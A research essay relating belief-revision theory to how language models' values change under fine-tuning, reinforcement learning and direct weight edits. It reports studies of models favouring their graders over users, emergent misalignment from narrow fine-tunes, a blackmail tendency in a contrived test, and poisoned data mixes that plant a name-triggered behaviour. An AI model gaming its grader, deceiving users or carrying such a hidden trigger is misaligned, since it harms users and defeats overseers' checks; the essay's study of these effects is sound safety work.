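Developers usually fine-tune a language model more than once. They teach it to follow instructions, then to prefer some answers to others, and customers may later train it again on their own data. The model's judgments may change as natural, restrained or lexicographic revision predicts, even though nobody programs it to follow any of these rules. If they change as natural or restrained revision predicts, an operator can test each fine-tune on a fresh copy and trust that those that are harmless alone will also be harmless in combination. Under lexicographic revision, fine-tunes that are harmless alone could still be harmful in combination.

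### A theorem about very small networks

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) models the training of a simple neural network as lexicographic revision combined with contraction. The network receives a row of zeros and ones and answers 0 or 1. Each possible row counts as a world, and the network's belief set contains whatever is true of every row to which it answers 1. Suppose the rows describe sales practices and 1 means "acceptable". The network's belief set then contains something close to m if it answers 0 to every deceptive practice.

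Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, and any step may change which rows the network accepts. Aravanis splits each change into a lexicographic revision, which removes the rows the network has stopped accepting, and a contraction, which adds the rows it has started to accept. If the old and new sets share no rows, the revision alone makes the whole change. In the contraction, which is the counterpart of lexicographic revision, an agent that stops believing a sentence ranks the worlds where the sentence is false above all others except those already at the top.

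Aravanis proves that one revision rule and one contraction rule can reproduce an entire course of training if the training satisfies a condition called SD. In effect, SD requires the network to change its answer to any row of inputs at most once. Aravanis thinks practical networks often meet this condition, though they aren't guaranteed to, and gives two examples. One network learned to answer 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1, and its accuracy on the eight possible rows rose from 50 to 100 percent over four stages. Another learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 30 small images and finished with 29 correct.

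The theorem gives little reason to prefer lexicographic revision to its rivals. Aravanis constructs the input for each step from the network's states before and after that step, so the model describes training after the fact and does not predict the next step. Beyond the AGM postulates, the proof uses only one property of lexicographic revision, CR2, by which worlds where the input is false keep their order. Natural and restrained revision also have this property, so either could replace lexicographic revision in the proof. In the example with three inputs, the network starts by accepting every row and then only rejects more of them. No step contradicts the network's earlier beliefs, so the AGM postulates alone determine the result.

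SD also excludes relapses, because a network that can change its answer to a row only once cannot return to its original answer. But some of the rules differ in whether they allow such a return.

Aravanis also reports that Schwind and colleagues have built classifiers that learn through improvement operators, the gradual kind of revision that Konieczny and Pino Pérez described, and that the classifiers compete well with standard machine-learning methods. Experiments are still needed to determine whether ordinary training resembles this kind of revision.

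### Four tests

The rules make different predictions about a model that learns one thing at a time. In the table below, the model starts with no opinions and accepts the inputs in the order shown. As before, m is "do not deceive users for gain" and a is "follow the operator's sales script"; b is an unrelated judgment. The last column shows graded strength under Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator, which adds one degree of firmness with each input.

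| Test and inputs | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: m, a, "not both" | keeps m | keeps m | rejects m | no view on m |
| Repetition: m, a three times, "not both" | keeps m | keeps m | rejects m | rejects m |
| Return: a, m, ¬m, ¬a | no view on m | believes m again | rejects m | rejects m |
| Spillover: b, m, ¬b | no view on m | keeps m | keeps m | keeps m |

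The conflict test has to be indirect because, if the second input were ¬m, Success would require the model to reject m in every column. A careful experimenter would also train a second copy on the same data with m and a in the opposite order. Each of the three standard rules would predict opposite verdicts on m from the two copies, whereas the numerical operator would predict the same verdict.

A real fine-tune uses thousands of examples, not one sentence, and usually changes how often a model gives an answer. The comparison with belief revision rules is therefore rough, and a result that seems to contradict a rule may mean that the experimenter misidentified the input.

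### When an old value conflicts with a new one

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values through two stages of training. They started with four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

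The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers, and it changed the models' stances quickly. When a Llama-3 model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was already near its peak after 9 percent of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15, when it trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. The shifts roughly followed the data, since 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

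Here the newest input prevailed, as the Success postulate requires. This result fits every column of the table, so it can't be used to choose between them. The models may also have had no firm stance beforehand, since they had never been trained on how to answer such questions.

In the second stage, Bhatia and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. The stances from the first stage mostly survived training on two popular datasets. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is a little strong, because under SIMPO, one of their three training methods, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.27. They attribute the general stability to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style. Almost nothing contradicted the older values, so any of the rules would predict that they survived.

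To create a real conflict, they then had a model write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts, and trained models to prefer one side. On immigration, the Llama-3 model's stance hardly changed under PPO, a method that penalises a model for departing from its behaviour at the start of the stage. Under another method, DPO, the result depended on the model's existing stance. Training towards support, which the model already favoured, shifted it by a large margin, 0.53, while training towards opposition moved it only partway and did not make opposition its main stance.

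This counts against all three rules and the numerical operator, since each satisfies Success. An improvement operator fits better because an input can make ¬m more plausible without making the agent believe it. Under natural revision, an input that agrees with existing beliefs changes nothing, so the shift towards support also counts against that rule. This evidence is weaker, though, because how often a model expresses a view is not the same as how hard the view is to dislodge.

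The result for PPO has a more practical explanation. The model's values moved further when Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, so how well an old value survived depended partly on a setting the trainers chose. The three standard rules have no such setting. Spohn's method comes closer, since someone has to decide how firmly to accept each input, although even a weakly accepted input must be believed.

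Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied only supervised fine-tuning to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production versions. To the researchers' surprise, the two versions scored about the same across safety tests. The rest of the production training did little to change the safety properties that supervised fine-tuning had given the models. The comparison does not establish whether that later training opposed the older values, so it cannot show that older values take priority, as they do under natural and restrained revision.

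Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests why earlier stages might matter so much. It studies reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. The model's initial dispositions affect which answers it produces, and an already common disposition can gain more than a rare one. If this happens in real training, an early value could persist because training has more opportunities to strengthen it. Unlike under natural revision, the value's age would not matter in itself.

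None of these studies runs the indirect conflict test, which would require teaching a model not to deceive users, then teaching it to follow a script, and only then giving it evidence that the script requires deception.

### Does repetition add strength?

None of the three standard rules counts how often an input arrives, but the amount of training data seems to matter for language models. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) treat training as data compression and argue that when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Developers train models on far more general text than examples of good conduct, so a disturbed model should tend to keep the patterns it learned from the general text and lose those from the later examples. Ji and colleagues observed this effect, and it was stronger in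 larger models and in models with more initial training data.

This looks like graded strength, with larger datasets leaving firmer commitments. But the initial training data are also the oldest, so a rule that favoured old commitments could produce the same pattern. Training a model on a small early dataset and a large later one could separate the two explanations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular kind of data distribution and that they did not test the effect systematically throughout training.

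Reinforcement learning provides a longer series of updates. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided with the grader more often. A disposition that grows over a run fits a rule that strengthens judgments by degrees better than one that puts a judgment at full strength after a single input.

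The growth is not inevitable, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the o3 result, but one successful case is not enough to establish that more reinforcement learning generally makes models favour their graders.

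Even o3's training did not consist of one input repeated, because a model meets many different tasks during a run. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that this variety matters, because a trick specific to one task is reinforced only by that task, whereas trying to please the grader can be reinforced by all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about why traits spread.

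The numerical operator also favours whatever fits many different inputs, which is why alternating between the script and "not both" eventually removed m. A strategy that earns reward in many tasks could become stronger relative to a protected judgment in much the same way, even if no task directly rewards giving up the judgment.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under selection, can also describe reinforcement learning. In simulations, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, but a trait that no output displayed could not spread, however well it would have been rewarded. The numerical operator has no such limit, because an input can always make the worlds that satisfy it the most plausible. A model that never produced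 a deceptive answer would be closer to an agent that had ruled out the worlds in which it deceives, at least until supervised training showed it some examples.

More data can also have little effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another's traits from such unrelated data, but this copy never answered in German. Training it for many more steps on the same lists made no difference, and using twenty times as many lists produced German in at most 4 percent of answers. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, however, reached 74 percent in one run with 100,000 examples. The number of examples is evidently too simple a measure of strength,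 even for one trait.

### Do displaced values return?

AGM's vacuity postulate requires a model to keep all its beliefs when training contradicts none of them, so such training cannot restore a judgment that the model has given up. In the table, restrained revision restores m only because the last input, ¬a, contradicts something the model still believes. If a model learned to reject m and then believed it again after a fine-tune on cookery, every rule in the table would be wrong, unless the recipes contradicted one of the model's other beliefs.

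Ji and colleagues' theory predicts something like this return. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the theory by comparing the model to a spring. General text pulls the model towards its original behaviour, so it is hard to train the model to behave well (resistance), and a later disturbance lets it move back (rebound). The summary also reports that training models to undo good conduct consistently gave a lower training loss, a measure of error, than training them to acquire it.

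That asymmetry is hard to express in the standard rules. Under each rule, one input of m installs the judgment and one input of ¬m removes it. Graded strength can account for the difference if the original behaviour has much more support. But the experiment trained models directly on the behaviour that returned, so it measured how easily someone could restore that behaviour, not whether it would return after unrelated training.

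According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, models with more training in good conduct revert faster when something disturbs them, because they have moved further from their stable starting point. Larger models also decline faster at first and more slowly later. If extra training in m ever made m easier to remove, that would violate C3, under which rehearsal cannot weaken a judgment. All three standard rules and the numerical operator satisfy C3.

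We could conclude that rehearsal had backfired only if the more thoroughly trained model ended up behaving worse than the less trained one after the same disturbance. A faster decline is not enough, because a model that starts with very good conduct has further to fall and may still behave better at the end. If the more thoroughly trained model did end up worse, the spring would describe training better than any of the rules, since pulling a spring further increases the force that pulls it back.

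A return also requires the model to retain some trace of what it learned before. There is good evidence that models retain at least a trace of when they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, then examined its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The average activations for the six datasets lay roughly along a line in the order of training, and the line's direction was similar across runs with different data. After the last stage, simple classifiers could accurately identify which stage a piece of material came from, and the model itself could use this information.

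Such a record is incompatible with amnesic revision, under which a conflict erases everything that came before. It also suggests that grades of plausibility do not capture a model's whole state. Spohn's grades, for example, do not record whether m or a came first. Natural and lexicographic revision leave a trace of the order but use it in opposite ways, so the finding does not show whether a model would prioritize the older material, the newer material or neither.

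### Does narrow training stay narrow?

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often changes a model's behavior beyond that subject. In an experiment that Clarke and colleagues build on, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer questions about birds using 208 obsolete names. The model then behaved as if it belonged to the 19th century in other contexts too. Betley and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or hostile answers well outside the subject of its training. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one subject.

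This may be compatible with AGM, depending on what the model learns from the fine-tune. If it learns only an old name for a hawk, under AGM it should keep its other beliefs, because the name is consistent with living in the 21st century. But if it treats the examples as evidence about who is speaking, the input is closer to "the speaker uses names from the 1830s", and a 19th-century speaker is then the most plausible explanation.

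A plausibility ordering can represent misalignment in the same way. Let d be the claim that careless financial advice is acceptable, and suppose that the model starts with this ordering:

{m¬d} | {¬md} | {md} | {¬m¬d}

The model believes m and rejects d. If it accepts d, the best remaining world is ¬md, so it also concludes that deceiving users for gain is acceptable. The world md, in which a narrowly misaligned model accepts careless advice but still rejects deception, is less plausible than ¬md. This is one way to express the finding of Soligo and colleagues. As in the example about competitors, AGM alone determines the result, so the finding fits all three standard rules equally well. The spread from careless advice to deception is then evidence about the model's plausibility order before the fine-tune, not about the rule.

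Natural revision predicts a distinctive spillover, in which giving up an older judgment leaves the model without a view on a newer one, as in the fourth test. To look for this, an experimenter would need to know when a model acquired each judgment and check whether only the later ones disappeared. The changes in these studies look different, because the models adopted new and sometimes opposite behaviour, and losing a view would not by itself turn a helpful assistant into a hostile one.

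Spillover affects many traits, and people are poor at predicting it. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured the effects on all 24. The group invited forecasts and scored them by their rank correlation with the results, where a score near 0 means the forecast gave no useful information. The best entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its blank cells counted as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was 0.85. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30. An operator who relies on judgment alone to decide which fine-tunes might affect m will therefore miss many of them.

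These results are also evidence against Parikh's axiom as a description of training, since the axiom protects beliefs that share no vocabulary with the input. But they cannot show that a model violates the axiom by mistake, because its training data may connect risky advice with deception even if sentences about them have no words in common.

Reading an update more carefully may not help much. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines attempts to remove unwanted traits from Gemini models by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. It covers three traits, including negative emotion and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that displayed such traits often worked surprisingly poorly. In the earlier example about competitors, a factual claim could pass a filter and remove m. Here the training data may not contain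 even a factual claim of that kind, because the trait can come from features of the examples that no reader would connect with it.

Looking inside the model is more promising. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject of the training. An operator could use such tools to investigate a fine-tune, but the result would not by itself show that the model had become more willing to give up m, because a trace of the training subject does not measure entrenchment.

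### Harmless data in combination

In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues also mixed the 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary lists. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't. That name had appeared only in prompts for the original 5,000 lists. Neither set of lists had this effect alone, so diluting the suspicious data with clean data strengthened its effect.

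The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour. The researchers took examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in the grading of its work, and paired them with a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts to teach a model to behave this way only when asked. A model trained solely on these examples gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time under the grading prompt, about as often as before training. In another run, these examples made up only 20 percent of the training data, and the rest were the model's own answers under an ordinary prompt. The rate then rose to 15.7 percent under the grading prompt but did not change under the ordinary one.

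Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. If every example contains both the name Michael and a request for numbers, the data can't separate their influence, and training tends to link the response to the request. The clean examples contain the request without the name, so the model learns to link the response to the name instead. This also explains why the most effective clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect on their own.

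The researchers mixed the two individually harmless datasets into one training set, whereas the earlier theorem concerns updates that arrive one after another. Their result therefore doesn't show that successive harmless updates can do what natural and restrained revision forbid. Accepting "a and not both" as a single input removes m under every rule, even though a and "not both" are each harmless alone. To test the theorem, someone would have to train a model on the two datasets in succession, in both orders, and check for the trait after each stage. If the trait appeared at the end although neither dataset had produced it alone, this would count against natural and restrained revision. Lexicographic revision and graded strength could both allow it.

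The result also shows a risk of rehearsal, in which developers mix examples of good conduct into a new dataset to preserve an old judgment. In this experiment, adding clean answers that reflected the model's normal behaviour made it behave worse under the special prompt. C3 covers only rehearsal of m itself, and examples gathered under ordinary conditions may rehearse something narrower, such as "do not deceive users when the prompt is ordinary". In that case, m would appear intact to an evaluator who used only ordinary prompts.

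## What happens to a judgment after many direct edits?

The input to a direct edit is a question and the answer the model should now give, which is much clearer than the input to a fine-tune. A long series of edits is therefore the closest thing in AI to the sequences of sentences in revision theory.

### How an edit works

The most common methods, known as locate-then-edit, assume that certain layers of a language model work as a memory. Each of these layers contains a table of weights, W, that turns one list of numbers into another. The incoming list, or key, represents a subject such as "the United States". The outgoing list, or value, influences what the model says about that subject. An editor first finds the layers that matter most for the answer, then searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, the editor solves for a small change to W that makes the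 subject's key produce the new value.

That change must also leave other answers alone. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the usual compromise as choosing the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new answers, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of the answers to preserve. The first term measures how far the edit misses its target, and the second measures how much it disturbs the answers to preserve. Nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in a model, so editing methods usually estimate K₀ from a random sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts, as does MEMIT, a method for changing many facts at once.

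AlphaEdit drops the second term and instead permits only changes that don't affect the answers for the stored keys K₀. Suppose each key is two numbers, the only stored key is (1, 0), and the key to edit is (1, 1). If W has a single row, adding (x, y) to it shifts the stored answer by x and the edited answer by x + y. AlphaEdit requires x to be 0, which keeps the stored answer fixed, but y can still bring the edited answer to its target. If the key to edit were (2, 0), no permitted change would affect its answer. Real models have few directions that the stored keys don't use at all, so AlphaEdit also permits changes along directions they barely use.

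A sample of Wikipedia facts is not designed to protect moral judgments, but a developer could add keys for m to it. Edits to other answers would then leave m unchanged, at least in that layer and for those wordings. However, an edit to m itself would also fail, so the developer would give up Success.

### Three measures and three postulates

Researchers usually check whether an edit produces the new answer (the counterpart of Success), whether the new answer also appears when the question is reworded, and whether other answers stay the same (the counterpart of minimal change). The first test is often weak. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else.

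The rewording test covers only a small part of logical closure, and models often fail even that part. Gupta and colleagues edited facts in question-and-answer form, then presented the same facts as sentences to complete. The models failed to produce the new answer about 70 percent of the time.

The test that other answers stay the same measures only the model's current answers. An edit that made m easier to change later, without changing any answer now, would get a perfect score.

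The usual tests also overstate how well edits work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly, making one edit at a time. On average, the edited model answered 38.5 percent of them correctly, whereas earlier work reported about 96 percent. The earlier tests gave the model the correct words as it generated its answer and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. Without this help, one edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name.

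### From a hundred edits to ten thousand

Early methods broke down quickly. Gupta and colleagues made series of up to 1,000 edits to two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. With ROME, which rewrites weights in a single layer, almost every new edit worked at first, but the models gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and 1,000th edits, a single edit made the model lose almost everything. Such edits left the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

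Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with a corrected version of ROME and their stricter test. After 1,000 edits, the models gave about 0.1 percent of the new answers. The average across six methods was about 10 percent, and the best method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5 percent. Success declined even with only 100 edits, which the researchers made with MEMIT in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch fell sharply as they added more batches, and the later batches were less successful even when new.

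AlphaEdit did much better on the usual measures. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Fang and colleagues found that 98.9 percent of the edits had succeeded, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. The model kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results and then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits the success rate was 49 percent, about what chance would give, since the test only compares the new answer with the old one. By 10,000 edits the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1.

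The same series of edits weakened an unrelated safety behaviour. After about 5,000 edits, the model became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. This is the closest evidence that unrelated edits can weaken something like m, although the model was losing its other abilities at the same time. The pattern also varies between models. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48 percent at 5,000 edits but was back at 98 percent by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was genuine.

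The number of edits made at once matters too. Fang and colleagues made their 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 20 times. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made one edit at a time, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. They trace the failure to how far the weights drift. The drift can grow in proportion to the number of edits if the method doesn't account for earlier edits, and can still grow with the logarithm of that number if the method also limits disturbance to them, as AlphaEdit does. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) adds that repeated edits distort the directions in the weights that matter most for general ability.

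Liu and colleagues' own method keeps the drift below a fixed limit. After each edit, the weights are exactly the same as if the editor had made all the edits so far in one batch. After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, 91.3 percent of the edits still held, and the model's MMLU score was 70.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000. Stability improved greatly, but the changes were far from minimal. The edits carried over to only 49 percent of reworded prompts, and the score for preserving other answers was 8.8 percent. On a second benchmark, these scores were 84.5 and 37.2 percent.

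*HiEdit* (2026) reports good results after 20,000 edits, while competing methods often failed, especially on the earliest edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits, though it did not have another model judge the answers at that scale. Its method relies on continually rescaling the updates. According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), this technique lets early edits make later ones more reliable, because new changes end up almost at right angles to old ones and interfere with them less.

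### Do edits accumulate as revisions would?

Many of these experiments use CounterFact, a benchmark in which each edit replaces a true answer with a false one, so every edit contradicts one of the model's beliefs. Natural and restrained revision predict a surprising result for a series of such edits.

Suppose that a system has fifty settled answers about its products, and that learning that any one of them was wrong would leave it confident of the other forty-nine. It then believes that at most one of the fifty is wrong. Because no single correction would overturn this belief, it survives all fifty corrections under natural and restrained revision. By Success, the system must accept the latest correction, so it takes the answer corrected last to be the only wrong one. Each new correction therefore makes the system return to its original answer on the question corrected just before.

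Lexicographic revision keeps all fifty corrections because they are consistent with one another. Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator also keeps them if the fifty facts are independent under its grades.

Liu and colleagues' model retained most of 10,000 such edits, so neither natural nor restrained revision describes it. Models edited with the less stable methods do not fit these rules either, because they lose old edits but also stop taking in new ones and lose unrelated abilities, which looks more like damage than revision.

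Edited models may not inherit the guarantee for m. The guarantee depends on condition D, which also makes natural and restrained revision cancel corrections. A method that accumulates corrections to independent facts cannot offer that guarantee for every belief. It might still offer it for m, but someone would have to show this separately.

The order of the edits makes no difference to the result of Liu and colleagues' method, so lexicographic revision does not describe it either. The method needs only the original weights and two running sums over all the edits. If two edits assign different values to the same key, the target is the midpoint between them, apart from a pull towards the original answer. Entering the second edit again moves the target to two thirds of the way from the first value to the second. Repetition therefore strengthens an edit, roughly as it does under the numerical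 operator, but the newest edit need not override the earlier one, and the midpoint may not correspond to either answer. This follows from the formula, and ordinary benchmarks do little to test it. Gupta and colleagues, for example, never edited the same subject twice.

### Edits to moral judgments

Ripa and Davies tested edits to moral judgments on GPT2-XL. ROME made the new judgment the most probable answer almost every time. It scored 0.79 out of 1 for keeping the new judgment when they reworded the verb that links the action to the judgment, for example from "demonstrates" to "showcases", but only 0.27 when they reworded the action. ROME attaches the new judgment to the phrase that describes the action, so a model that has learned to call cheating in an exam "creative" may still call committing academic dishonesty "dishonest". LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra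 weights, scored 0.93 and 0.86 on the same tests.

Ripa and Davies found almost no effect on neighbouring moral judgments, but they describe their test for such effects as limited. It measures the absolute change in a word's probability, which is tiny if the word was improbable to begin with, even if its probability doubles.

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* reports contrary evidence. In its experiments, a single edit to one moral scenario changed a model's accuracy on many others, for better or worse depending on the edit. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most easily, while judgments about duties were more resistant. General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so an operator who tested only those would miss the moral change. After harmful edits with ROME, for instance, Llama 3's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2 to 61.8 percent.

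The two results are compatible, since a model can apply a new judgment unreliably to rewordings of the edited case and still change its answers to other moral questions. But the combination fits poorly with revision theory, in which an agent that accepts a sentence should accept it in every wording and change its other judgments only where its plausibility ordering requires it.

### Is an edit a belief revision?

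*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on editing has inherited the unsolved problems of belief revision. It lists twelve problems about what an edited model should believe, how to test it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

An edit often fits many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the edit alone doesn't determine whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or neither. In revision theory, the agent's plausibility ordering settles this. But an evaluator who does not know the model's ordering cannot tell a bad revision from a good revision of unusual beliefs.

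Edits also arrive without context. The edit "the Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. Hase and colleagues want models to accept any correction from a trusted source, however radical, and to resist falsehoods from untrusted ones, but the edit does not contain the information needed to tell these apart. Stalnaker makes much the same complaint about theories of iterated revision.

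Hase and colleagues also doubt that editing triggers any process of belief revision. An edit raises the probability of certain words. Models learn from fixed collections of text and human ratings, and neither requires them to work out what else should change when a fact does. They acknowledge some evidence on the other side, since models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative. A model may also imitate many speakers without having beliefs of its own, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

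To measure how well a model updates related answers after an edit, researchers trained a small model from scratch on statements about an artificial world, where they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit. In one case they changed where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university but not the new occupation. When a related answer should have changed, the model got it right 1 percent of the time. It also failed to affirm that the edited sentence "is true".

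The related answers were only probable consequences, so AGM's closure postulate does not require them. It does require that anyone who accepts a sentence also accept that the sentence is true. But the model had just 83 million parameters and seems never to have learned what words like "not" and "or" mean, so its failures may reflect its own limits more than the effects of editing.

One could reply that an edit is like correcting a database entry, so keeping the entries consistent is the developer's job. Hase and colleagues take this view seriously, but note that developers also train models to be truthful and consistent, which goes beyond storage. Work on long sequences of edits mostly does not address the question. Liu and colleagues, for example, define the best edit as the one that minimises a weighted version of the two-part error above, which does not account for what follows from the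 new answer.

### Fifty edits and then a conflict

Suppose the sales system believes m, and an operator makes fifty edits that seem unrelated to m. Each edit replaces a settled answer. The last one makes the system believe that it should advertise a discount as a customer's final chance, which it previously believed it should not do. The operator then makes one more edit. This edit might be ¬m, or it might be the claim that the discount never ends, so advertising it this way would deceive people. The second version amounts to the claim that m and the new belief about advertising cannot both be true.

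| Stage | Natural and restrained | Lexicographic | Numerical, with m firmer than the newest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fifty edits | keeps m and only the newest answer | keeps m and all fifty answers | keeps m and all fifty answers |
| Then ¬m | rejects m and returns to all the old answers | rejects m, keeps all fifty | rejects m, keeps all fifty |
| Or "not both" | keeps m, drops the advertisement | rejects m, keeps all fifty | keeps m, drops only the advertisement |

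If the edits had filled gaps in the system's knowledge, natural and restrained revision would have kept all fifty until the conflict, but the verdicts on m would be the same.

No known study has tested m in this way. Existing evidence bears on each stage separately and comes from models far smaller than today's best.

With a stable method, fifty edits would probably leave m in place if the model learned it in its original training, since general ability and refusals have survived thousands of edits. It would be less safe if an earlier edit had installed it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the first batch of edits deteriorated within 100 edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), the proposed method's overall score on one of two models fell from 67.3 percent after 20 edits to 59.2 percent after 40.

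A direct edit to ¬m would probably succeed for the wording the operator used. But Ripa and Davies's results suggest that, with ROME, the system would often still condemn the same deception under another description, which none of the formal rules allows.

The effect of the "not both" edit is harder to predict. If larger models handle the consequences of edits as badly as the one that Hase and colleagues built, the system would repeat that the advertisement is deceptive, but would still believe that it should not deceive users and that it should run the advertisement. An evaluator who asked about m would find it intact, but only because the system had not drawn the conclusion that puts m at risk. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might notice the conflict and have to choose between the conflicting beliefs. To find out, an experimenter would need to make the fifty-one edits,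 then ask the system whether deception is wrong and also ask it to write the advertisement.
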